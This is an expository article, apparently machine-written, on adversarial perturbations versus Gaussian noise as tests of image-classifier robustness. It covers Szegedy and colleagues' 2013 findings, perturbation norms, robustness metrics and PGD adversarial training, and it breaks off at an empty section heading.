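# Adversarial Perturbations and Random Noise as Tests of Neural Network Robustness

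## What separates an adversarial perturbation from random noise?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, found by search, that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Adding one to a photograph produces an adversarial example, which may look exactly like the original to a person. Random noise is drawn from a fixed probability distribution and does not depend on the model. Usually each pixel value receives an independent draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Researchers use both to test neural networks, and the results can differ sharply. A network that classifies images correctly despite heavy noise may fail under an adversarial perturbation a small fraction of the size.

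### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, holds greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, so each image is 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Each pixel has three colour values, so each image is 3,072 numbers. Researchers commonly crop photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, to 224 × 224 pixels, which gives about 150,000 numbers. They also tend to divide the stored values by 255, so that each runs from 0 to 1.

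An image made of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional input space, with one coordinate per pixel value. Every possible 28 × 28 image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and the vast majority of these images look like television static. A perturbation is a vector from one point to another.

A classifier assigns a label to every point in its input space. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual form, in which the network turns the d input numbers into one score per class and the label is the class with the highest score. As a picture of a cat gradually blends into a picture of a dog, the class with the highest score eventually changes. The points where the label changes make up the decision boundary, a surface that divides the input space into regions with different labels. With only two classes, a single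 number is enough, given by the discriminant function. The label depends on whether this number is above or below zero, and the boundary lies where it equals zero.

An attacker needs to know which way the decision boundary lies, and can find out with a method used to train the network. Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network scores the correct class poorly. A procedure called backpropagation computes how the loss responds to each of the network's internal weights, and it can also compute how the loss responds to each pixel value. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this to generate attacks with little computation. The result is the input gradient, a list of d numbers that each give the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value increases. Together they give the direction in which the loss rises fastest,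 which random noise does not use. For a linear classifier, whose discriminant function is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, the gradient of that function is the list of weights and is the same for every image. In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, so an attacker takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and steps again.

### How large is a small change?

Researchers often measure the size of a perturbation by its L2 norm or its L∞ norm. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The two norms can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders. Changing one MNIST pixel from black to white gives a perturbation with both norms equal to 1, while brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives one with a smaller L∞ norm, 0.1, but a larger L2 norm,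 2.8. The L2 norm is never smaller than the L∞ norm and never more than √d times as large, where d is the number of pixel values.

Neither norm directly measures how visible a change is. Huang and colleagues note that a distance between images should ideally reflect how similar they look to a person, and the norms are practical substitutes. Goodfellow and colleagues give an argument for L∞ that does not depend on human vision. Images often store 8 bits per pixel value, which discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. If every pixel value changes by less than that, a classifier's output should not change.

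The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the change to one pixel value, not the size of the whole perturbation. Each squared change averages σ², so the squared changes to all d pixel values sum to about dσ², and the perturbation's L2 length is about σ√d. The actual length varies little. At σ = 0.1, its standard deviation is about 0.07 regardless of the number of pixels, so almost every draw on CIFAR-10 has a length close to 5.5. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise therefore places images near the surface of a sphere centered on the original image, rather than clustering them close to it, and the sphere's radius grows with the size of the image.

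| Dataset | Numbers per image (d) | √d | L2 length of noise at σ = 0.1 | L2 length of a 1/255 change to every value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 2.8 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 5.5 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 crop | 150,528 | 388 | 38.8 | 1.5 |

Noise with a σ of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of about 5.5 and an L∞ norm of roughly 0.37. The L∞ norm is larger than σ because a few of the 3,072 draws fall far out in the tails. These figures assume that values outside the range from 0 to 1 are not clipped. Comparing noise with an adversarial perturbation means little unless both are measured in the same unit.

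Per-pixel averages are another source of confusion. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) reported the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the L2 length divided by √d. A distortion of 0.06 on MNIST is thus a total length of 0.06 × 28, or about 1.7. The per-pixel figure can be compared directly with σ, because Gaussian noise with σ = 0.06 also has a length of about 1.7. A perturbation with an L2 length of 1.7 is shorter than MNIST noise with σ = 0.1, which has a length of about 2.8, but comparing 1.7 directly with 0.1 would make the perturbation seem seventeen times larger than the noise.

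### Nearest error and share of errors

Both tests measure a classifier's error set, which *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines as all the points in input space where the classifier is wrong. The paper assumes that a perturbed picture keeps the correct label of the original, which is reasonable as long as a person could still recognise it.

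For a correctly classified image, the boundary distance is the distance to the nearest point of the error set, or the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The error rate under noise is the fraction of the surrounding noise that falls inside the error set, or the probability that the model mislabels a randomly perturbed copy of the image. Because the boundary distance is a minimum, a single point can determine it, but no single point affects the error rate, which is a proportion.

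Boundary distance and the error rate under noise also require different methods. It is generally not feasible to compute a deep network's boundary distance exactly, so Ford and colleagues run an attack and report the nearest error it finds, though a better search might find a nearer one. Estimating the error rate under noise requires no search, just counting the mistakes on many noisy copies of an input. This count can miss rare errors, so a network that makes no mistakes on a thousand copies could still have an error rate of about 0.3%.

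Which of two classifiers is more robust can depend on whether they are tested with adversarial perturbations or random noise. For example, a hypothetical image with only two pixel values can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, and we can suppose that noise always moves it to a random spot on a circle of radius 1 around that point. Classifier A is wrong only inside a horizontal strip, 0.02 wide, that begins 0.1 to the right of the image and extends to the edge of the sheet. This strip contains about 0.3% of the circle's circumference. Classifier B is wrong everywhere beyond a vertical line 0.5 to the right of the image, and that region contains a third of the circumference. An attacker can therefore fool A with a step one fifth as long as B requires, but B makes about a hundred times as many mistakes under noise.

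Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit, much like the errors of classifier A. In thousands of dimensions, even an error set with a flat boundary can be nearby but rarely hit, whereas in the flat drawing it would need an odd shape, because a straight line at distance 0.1 would catch 47% of the circle. Ford and colleagues calculate that if a flat boundary in CIFAR-10's input space catches 1% of noise at σ = 0.1, it lies only 0.23 from the image, while the noise moves the image 5.5. Spread evenly over the picture, a perturbation of length 0.23 changes each pixel value by about one grey level in 255.

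### Noise and attacks before 2013

Random noise entered neural network research as a training aid. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) cites 1991 experiments by Sietsma and Dow in which networks trained on noisy inputs did better on new data. The intuition was that noise blurs each training example and so stops the network from fitting it too exactly. Bishop analysed the effect of weak noise by expanding the network's output in powers of the noise. The first-order term averages to zero because the noise is as likely to raise a pixel value as to lower it. The remainder is proportional to the noise variance, and for the purposes of training it reduces to a penalty on the squared derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Adding weak noise is therefore equivalent to training on clean data while discouraging steep responses, which is a form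 of regularisation. Those derivatives are closely related to the input gradient that attackers would later follow, but Bishop's purpose was better accuracy on ordinary data, and he did not search for a damaging direction.

The study of deliberate attacks came out of computer security. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces the first work on fooling learned classifiers to 2004, when *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game. The filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence each word gives for or against spam and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer's best reply is the least editing that brings the total below the threshold. That amount of editing is already a distance to the decision boundary, measured in word changes instead of Euclidean length. On a collection with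 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 without tampering, all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 well-chosen words, and 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms. A filter rebuilt to counter the word-adding strategy missed 93, but it was built with exact knowledge of what the spammer would do.

Naive Bayes is a linear classifier in this setting, and some researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be safer. Biggio and Roli recall a 2013 study by Šrndić and Laskov of a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files, in which the most aggressive evasion strategy worked on 0.025% of the files. That strategy suited linear models and had not been designed for this detector. Biggio and Roli conclude that surviving an attack not designed for a model gives no information about how the model would fare against stronger, worst-case attacks. This caution applies even more to random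 noise, which isn't designed to fool any model.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, describes an attack that does work on nonlinear models. It follows the gradient of the discriminant function downhill, within a fixed distance of the original, until the malicious sample passes as legitimate. On PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, 5 to 10 additions almost always defeated a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the period. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, because their discriminant function is nearly flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. Adding a term that pulled the search towards known legitimate files often got it moving again.

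The same paper also demonstrates the attack on MNIST, altering a correctly recognised "3" so that a classifier labels it "7", although the altered digit only weakly resembles a 7. Biggio and Roli later presented this as an attack on a nonlinear model, but the original paper specifies a linear one and attacks nonlinear models only in its malware detection experiments.

By 2013, researchers already knew that an attacker could fool a classifier and that gradients made this easy. But the limits on change in this work represented the attacker's effort or cost, so the changes could be plainly visible, such as twenty extra words in an email. Biggio and colleagues aimed for confident mistakes rather than the smallest change. They argued that shifting the threshold would easily stop a sample that only just crossed the boundary.

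According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, expecting the background or the object's shape to change. The changes they found were almost invisible. This contradicted the assumption that a good network will keep giving the correct class a high probability within some small radius of a training image. Szegedy and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and much of computer vision had taken it for granted.

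## What did Szegedy and colleagues find in 2013?

Szegedy and colleagues reported two surprising findings about trained neural networks. The first was that random combinations of a network's units seemed to respond to features just as meaningful as those of single units. The second, which made the paper famous, was that for every image they tried, a search found a barely visible change that made the network give the wrong label. The paper appeared in 2014 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. ICLR (2024) made it runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on adversarial attacks and defences.

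### The assumption under test

Researchers valued deep networks for generalising between images that are far apart in input space. Two photographs of a car from different angles may differ in almost every pixel value, but a good network should recognise the car in both. Researchers took for granted the easier task of keeping the correct label under any small change to an image. Many older methods have this smoothness built in, and it matches how people see, since a change too small to notice does not normally turn a car into something else.

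High accuracy on new photographs hardly tests the assumption, because new photographs usually lie far from the training ones. A network could label nearly all of them correctly and still mislabel images that differ only slightly from each one. Szegedy and colleagues therefore searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network mislabel it.

### The search

For an image x with m pixel values, a classifier f and a chosen wrong label l, the problem is to find the perturbation r that solves:

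minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The optimisation minimises the L2 length of the perturbation. The first condition requires the classifier to give the altered image the label l, and the second keeps every pixel value between black and white, so the result is still a valid image. The solution is the closest image to x that the classifier labels l. The boundary distance is the smallest of these lengths over all wrong labels.

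The condition f(x + r) = l is hard to work with, because it is either true or false and gives no sign of whether a failed attempt came close. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a loss that falls as the network becomes more confident in l:

minimise c‖r‖₂ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

This is a penalty method, in which the number c sets how heavily the perturbation's length counts relative to missing the target label. To solve the problem for a given c, they used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm. It uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the function curves, which lets it choose better steps than going straight downhill. The box constraint keeps the pixel values in range. The variables are the pixel values, while the network's weights stay fixed. Tabacof and Valle (2015) point out in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial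 Images* that this makes the problem far smaller than training a network. An MNIST image has only 784 variables.

The remaining step is a line search over c. If c is very large, the penalty on the perturbation's size outweighs the loss, and the image keeps its label. If c is very small, the search reaches the label l, but the perturbation may be larger than necessary. The best value is the largest c that still produces l. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they looked for the minimum c, which does not fit their formula. Tabacof and Valle attach the constant to the loss instead, so the best value is the lowest one that works. They double the constant until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halve the interval between the last failure and the last success.

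The penalty method would find the closest misclassified image exactly if the loss were convex, because a convex loss has no misleading local minima. Neural network losses are generally not convex, so the search may settle on a misclassified image that is not the closest. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built attacks that found closer adversarial examples than the leading methods of the time.

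Even this approximate search worked on every image Szegedy and colleagues tried. They published a random selection of altered photographs that AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition, labelled "ostrich". Over 64 photographs, the average distortion was 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two grey levels out of 255. For a 224 × 224 colour image, this gives the distortion a Euclidean length of about 2.5. They also fooled a car detector built on a network trained on about ten million YouTube images.

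### The noise controls

The search alone could not show that the direction of a perturbation mattered, because the networks might have misclassified the images after any change of the same size. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to MNIST images.

Szegedy and colleagues trained six classifiers. Three were linear, with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights. Two were networks with two hidden layers each, with 100 units per layer in one network and 200 in the other. The last put a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns features by reconstructing its input. They measured the average adversarial distortion needed to reduce each classifier's accuracy on the training images to zero, and its error rate under two levels of noise.

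| Classifier | Errors on unaltered images | Adversarial distortion per pixel for 100% errors | Errors under noise, σ = 0.1 | Errors under noise, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, light weight decay | 6.7% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, heavier weight decay | 10% | 0.1 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, extreme weight decay | 21.2% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Network, 100 units per hidden layer | 0% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
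| Network, 200 units per hidden layer | 0% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder with linear classifier | 0.57% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

The two networks made no mistakes at σ = 0.1, although this noise was more than one and a half times as long as the adversarial perturbations that fooled them on every image. At σ = 0.3, the noise was about five times as long as those perturbations and caused errors on 5% of images or fewer. Two of the linear classifiers did slightly better with mild noise than with none, probably because the noise figures come from a sample of the training images.

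The best-known comparison uses much stronger noise. At σ = 1, the noise has a standard deviation equal to the full range from black to white, and the digits are hardly readable. Accuracy was still 51%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Adversarial examples with distortions of about 0.06 left the digits easy to read but reduced accuracy to 0%. The total length of the noise is about 28, roughly 16 times the adversarial perturbations' length of about 1.7. Clipping the noisy pixels to the valid range would reduce the noise's length to about 14, still eight times the adversarial length.

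Szegedy and colleagues made a more informative comparison, at equal length, in their second experiment. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, trained two networks on one half and a third on the other, and altered the test images. The "100-100" networks have two hidden layers of 100 units each, and the "123-456" network has hidden layers of 123 and 456 units.

| Change to the test images | Size per pixel | Errors: 100-100, first half | Errors: 123-456, first half | Errors: 100-100, second half |
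|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | about 2% | about 2% | about 2% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Found on 100-100, first half | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Found on 123-456, first half | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Found on 100-100, second half | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Found on 100-100, first half, amplified | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
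| Found on 123-456, first half, amplified | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Found on 100-100, second half, amplified | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |

The search for adversarial perturbations continued until each image was misclassified, so the 100% error rates are unsurprising. The more informative result is how small the perturbations could be. Random noise of the same size raised the error rate by at most about half a percentage point, so size alone does not explain the perturbations' effect.

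These controls used only small images of digits and networks without the convolutional layers that most image classifiers use. Tabacof and Valle later found the same basic contrast in OverFeat, a large convolutional network. It labelled original ImageNet photographs very consistently when they added noise, even though they could find adversarial examples for the same photographs.

### Transfer to other networks

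The results in the same table also help test whether the mistakes came from overfitting. A network overfits when it learns quirks of its training images as well as what the images in each class really have in common. If adversarial perturbations exploited these quirks, they should affect a network trained on different images no more than noise does, because that network would have learned different quirks.

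Adversarial perturbations found on a network trained on one half of the data caused error rates of 5.1% to 8.2% on networks trained on the other half, compared with 2.2% to 2.6% for random noise of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues then increased the perturbations to 0.1 per pixel without changing their direction. These error rates rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still caused error rates below 3%. The networks were therefore vulnerable to changes in some of the same directions, and shared training images could not explain this.

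Transfer between different kinds of classifier, all trained on the full training set, varied much more. Perturbations found on the 100-unit network fooled the lightly regularised linear classifier on 28.9% of images but the 200-unit network on only 6.6%. The most transferable perturbations came from the linear classifier with extreme weight decay, which was the least accurate of the six classifiers. They caused error rates of 48.1% and 47% on the two networks, about ten times the rates caused by noise more than twice as large. They were also the largest adversarial perturbations, at 0.14 per pixel, which probably explains some of their success.

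The strength of this evidence against overfitting depends on the size of the perturbations. At their original size, more than nine in ten of the adversarial examples failed to fool a network trained on the other half of the data, and Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that the effect weakened considerably. These minimal perturbations are mostly specific to one network. They push an input just past that network's decision boundary, so a network with a slightly different boundary can still classify it correctly. Amplified perturbations push the input further, which allows for such differences, so they provide stronger evidence that the networks share a weakness.

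Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted the overfitting explanation for a simpler reason. In slides for a reading group, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), Shalizi writes that the networks did well on new images from the same source, so they were not overfitting in any obvious sense. They could still have been overfitting in a way that ordinary test images don't reveal, which is why the experiment with separate training sets was worth doing.

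If networks share these errors, training on them might improve accuracy in general. Szegedy and colleagues tried this with a 100-unit network, mixing a constantly refreshed set of adversarial examples into its training data. The error rate on unaltered test images fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% for dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training. The gain appeared only when they also attacked the outputs of the hidden layers, and attacks on the higher layers seemed to help most. They contrasted their method with the random distortions that researchers already used in training, which come from the same distribution however the network changes. But these error rates measure accuracy on unaltered images, not robustness, and Shalizi wondered whether such training merely moved the adversarial examples elsewhere.

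### How much can a network stretch a small change?

Szegedy and colleagues also examined the networks' weights to look for the source of the instability. They used the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If a layer has a Lipschitz constant of 10, two inputs that are 0.1 apart give outputs at most 1 apart.

A typical layer in AlexNet multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and replaces negative values with zero. The matrix can stretch a distance by at most its largest singular value. Adding constants does not change distances, and replacing negative values with zero cannot increase them. The largest singular value is therefore an upper bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant. Stretching factors multiply from layer to layer, so the product of the layer bounds is an upper bound for the whole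 network.

The bounds for AlexNet's eight layers ranged from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth, and their product is about 790,000. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small bounds would guarantee that no adversarial examples exist, but large bounds do not show that any do. They also said that the bounds could not explain why adversarial examples transfer. They proposed penalising the bounds during training, which might improve accuracy on new data.

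Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state the guarantee exactly in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The margin is the gap between the two highest class scores. If the network's scores have a Lipschitz constant L in the L2 norm, no perturbation shorter than the margin divided by (√2 × L) can change the label. With a margin of 10 and L = 790,000, the guarantee covers perturbations up to a length of about 0.000009, which is smaller than a change of one grey level in a single pixel value.

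So we can learn almost nothing about real images from a product of this size. Multiplying the layer bounds assumes that the change leaving each layer points exactly along the direction that the next layer stretches most, which need not happen. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested how loose the bound is for the five convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet. The product of the layer bounds was 2,510, but the largest stretching factor among a million random pairs of ImageNet photographs was 0.0073. They also treated the network as linear very close to each of 500 photographs and calculated the largest stretching factor there. The highest value was 1.44.

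The bound was therefore more than a thousand times the steepest slope they found. But the slope beside a photograph could still be about 200 times as steep as any comparison between photographs had suggested. Zou and colleagues found that the steepest direction differed from one photograph to the next, and that the steepness lasted only over short distances. This fits the 2013 result well, because tests on separate photographs would miss such slopes, while a search that follows the gradient at one image would find them.

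Tighter bounds are hard to compute. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for large networks. For the whole of AlexNet, treating the layers separately gave them a bound of 36 million, and partly accounting for how neighbouring layers line up reduced it to about 5.5 million. They still expected the true value to be much lower.

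Shalizi's objection was more basic: he found the Lipschitz analysis "not very persuasive" as an answer. A Lipschitz constant is a global property, so one steep place anywhere in input space can determine it, even among images that look like static. Adversarial examples are a local problem because they lie close to ordinary photographs. The measurements by Zou and colleagues support this criticism, since the useful information came from slopes at particular images.

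### Pockets like the rational numbers

Szegedy and colleagues offered a possible explanation for how a network could label about 98% of new digits correctly and yet misclassify images very close to each of them. They conjectured that adversarial examples lie in pockets of such low probability that a test set would almost never contain one, yet the pockets would be "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that there is one near virtually every image. They added that they did not have a deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur, and left the question to later research.

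Any interval, however short, contains infinitely many rational numbers (those that can be written as fractions), yet a number drawn at random from the interval has zero probability of being rational. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a toy classifier meant to separate positive from negative numbers. It classifies every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. Its accuracy on randomly drawn numbers is therefore perfect, even though each of them has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it.

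The example shows that a classifier can have perfect test accuracy and still make errors near every input. Tanay and Griffin object that nobody had explained why a network would learn anything so strange. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed only to the high nonlinearity of deep networks.

The analogy with rational numbers cannot be literally true of a neural network. The class scores change continuously with the pixel values, so if the correct class is ahead by some margin, it stays ahead for every sufficiently small change. The Lipschitz bounds give a distance within which this must hold, though a tiny one. Errors can therefore be close to an image, but not arbitrarily close, whereas there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number. Also, wherever a wrong class is clearly ahead, there is a small region of errors around that point, which random noise has some chance of hitting.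 The analogy can still hold in a looser sense, that the error set comes near most images and takes up very little of the space around them.

The 2013 experiments also provide evidence against pockets as a general explanation. The lightly regularised linear classifier has flat decision boundaries and no scattered pockets, yet it was about as easy to fool as the networks, with an average distortion of 0.062. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the vulnerability of such simple models as a reason to look for the cause in linearity. Tanay and Griffin reply that a linear classifier's perturbations on MNIST are visible and resemble the difference between two average digits, so they may have little connection to the imperceptible ones that fool deep networks on photographs.

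Another idea in Shalizi's notes from the autumn of 2014 was that the networks were doing exactly what their designers had trained them to do. Even ten million training images leave large gaps around each image, and training a network to do well on those images does not ensure that it behaves smoothly in the gaps. Shalizi also asked whether other classifiers, such as support vector machines, had the same weakness. Biggio and colleagues had already shown that attackers could evade support vector machines, although with larger changes.

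David Choi, who was in the audience, suggested that the cause might be high dimension itself, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional body is near its surface. In a 784-dimensional ball, the outermost 1% of the radius contains 99.96% of the volume. If the region belonging to a class is at all similar, most points in it are near a decision boundary. Real digits are not spread evenly through such a region, so the argument is suggestive at best, but it does not assume pockets or overfitting.

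Researchers still disagree about the cause. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that each class occupies far too much of the input space. They studied a CIFAR-10 network that classified 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. The images it confidently assigned to a single class varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real pictures of one class vary along about 10 by the same measure. A region that extends in nearly every direction is likely to pass close to any given image. Random noise added to that image can still rarely land in the region, so this account is compatible with the noise controls of 2013.

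## How did the finding become a definition of robustness?

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that would change a network's answer. Most later researchers fix a maximum size and check whether any perturbation up to that size changes the answer. Repeating this check across a test set gives a percentage, which is easy to compare between models and to train for. Nearly every defence paper surveyed in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) used a score of this kind.

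### Two ways to score a model

Take a test set of n images, where image xᵢ has the correct label yᵢ, and a classifier f. Let dᵢ be the boundary distance of xᵢ, counted as zero if the model already gets the image wrong. The first measure is the average boundary distance:

(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

The second is robust accuracy at a perturbation budget ε, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define as the share of images that the model labels correctly under every allowed perturbation:

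share of images with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An image therefore counts towards robust accuracy only if its boundary distance is greater than ε. At ε = 0, robust accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered images, which researchers call clean accuracy. As ε grows, robust accuracy can fall but never rise.

Each measure has its own kind of attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that an attacker can either minimise the size of the perturbation or maximise the loss within a fixed size. The 2013 search minimised the size.

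The two measures can disagree about which model is better. Here are made-up boundary distances for two models on five inputs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Input 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Input 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Input 4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Input 5 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Average boundary distance | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 40% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 1 | 40% | 0% |

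Model A has the larger average because two of its inputs are very far from the boundary, but an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can fool it on the other three. The same attacker can't fool Model B on any input, though a budget of 1 is enough to fool it on all of them. If we plot robust accuracy against the budget ε, the area under the curve equals the average boundary distance. The average therefore summarises the whole curve, while a leaderboard score is the robust accuracy at a single ε.

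A model that does well at one perturbation budget can do badly at a slightly larger one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST network to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the budget was slightly above 0.3.

### How large should the budget be?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that when classes are well separated, a classifier should ignore changes smaller than 1/255, the precision of an 8-bit image. This argument gives one principled way to choose a limit on perturbation size. Because the precision applies to each pixel value separately, the limit is naturally stated in the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any pixel value.

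Even this tiny budget can be enough for an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph with ε = 0.007, which corresponded to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's own rescaling. They used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

δ = ε × sign(input gradient)

Every pixel value moves by the full budget, up if that raises the loss and down otherwise.

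For MNIST, however, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used ε = 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, which is unrelated to sensor precision. The paper's justification was that each MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, so a classifier should cope with changes of this size, and that people can still read the digits. With changes this large, one gradient step fooled a simple linear classifier on 99.9% of test images and a neural network on 89.4%.

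The common budgets are based on this second kind of argument. Croce and colleagues took theirs from earlier papers, where researchers had chosen them so that the correct label should stay the same. The usual L∞ budgets are 8/255 (eight grey levels) for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 (four grey levels) for ImageNet. The usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a CIFAR-10 perturbation with an L2 length of up to 1.7, about a third of the length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1.

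There is also a limit to how large a perturbation any classifier can withstand. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly except by luck. An earlier paper had nevertheless reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, measured only against the fast gradient sign method.

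A fixed budget also removes the need for someone to decide the correct label of each altered image. Gilmer and colleagues note that every image within ε of a labelled one automatically inherits its label. Goodfellow was one of those colleagues, and they add that he and his co-authors on the earlier paper had intended this as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems.

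### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues turned the measure into a training objective. Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss L small on the training images. They replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

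The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network to withstand it. Min–max problems like this go back to Abraham Wald's statistical work in the 1930s and 1940s. If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no perturbation within the budget can change its label, even if it comes from an attack that nobody has invented yet.

The guarantee depends on solving the inner problem, which Mądry and colleagues did approximately with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack works as follows:

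1. Start at a random point within the budget around the image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has moved more than ε from its original, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, each round computes:

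x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α × sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

where Π is the projection and the gradient is taken with respect to the image. The name says "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 8 grey levels, a step of 2 and seven rounds. A pixel with a value of 100 may therefore range from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 105. If raising the value raises the loss, the first round moves it to 107. The second would move it to 109, but the projection cuts this to 108. If the gradient at that pixel changes sign in the third round, the value drops to 106.

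The training algorithm then updates the weights using the altered images instead of the originals. Danskin's theorem implies that this lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training. This training takes more computation, because seven rounds of attack require seven extra gradient calculations for every weight update.

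PGD could still have missed much worse perturbations. To look for them, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points within the budget, yet their final losses were nearly the same. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses, though they acknowledged that isolated worse points could exist.

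The resulting CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its measured robust accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven rounds of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The network was the same in all three tests, so the lower figures were better estimates of its robustness.

Training against the one-step attack would have taken much less compute, but it failed at large budgets. The networks learned to handle the narrow set of examples that the attack produced and had no robustness to PGD. Researchers are still trying to make fast training reliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, from 2026, starts from a fast method that collapses in half of its training runs, and adds a safeguard that prevented the collapse in all four CIFAR-10 runs. It reports 50.45%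 robust accuracy with the safeguard at the usual budget of 8/255.

### Why attacks overestimate robustness

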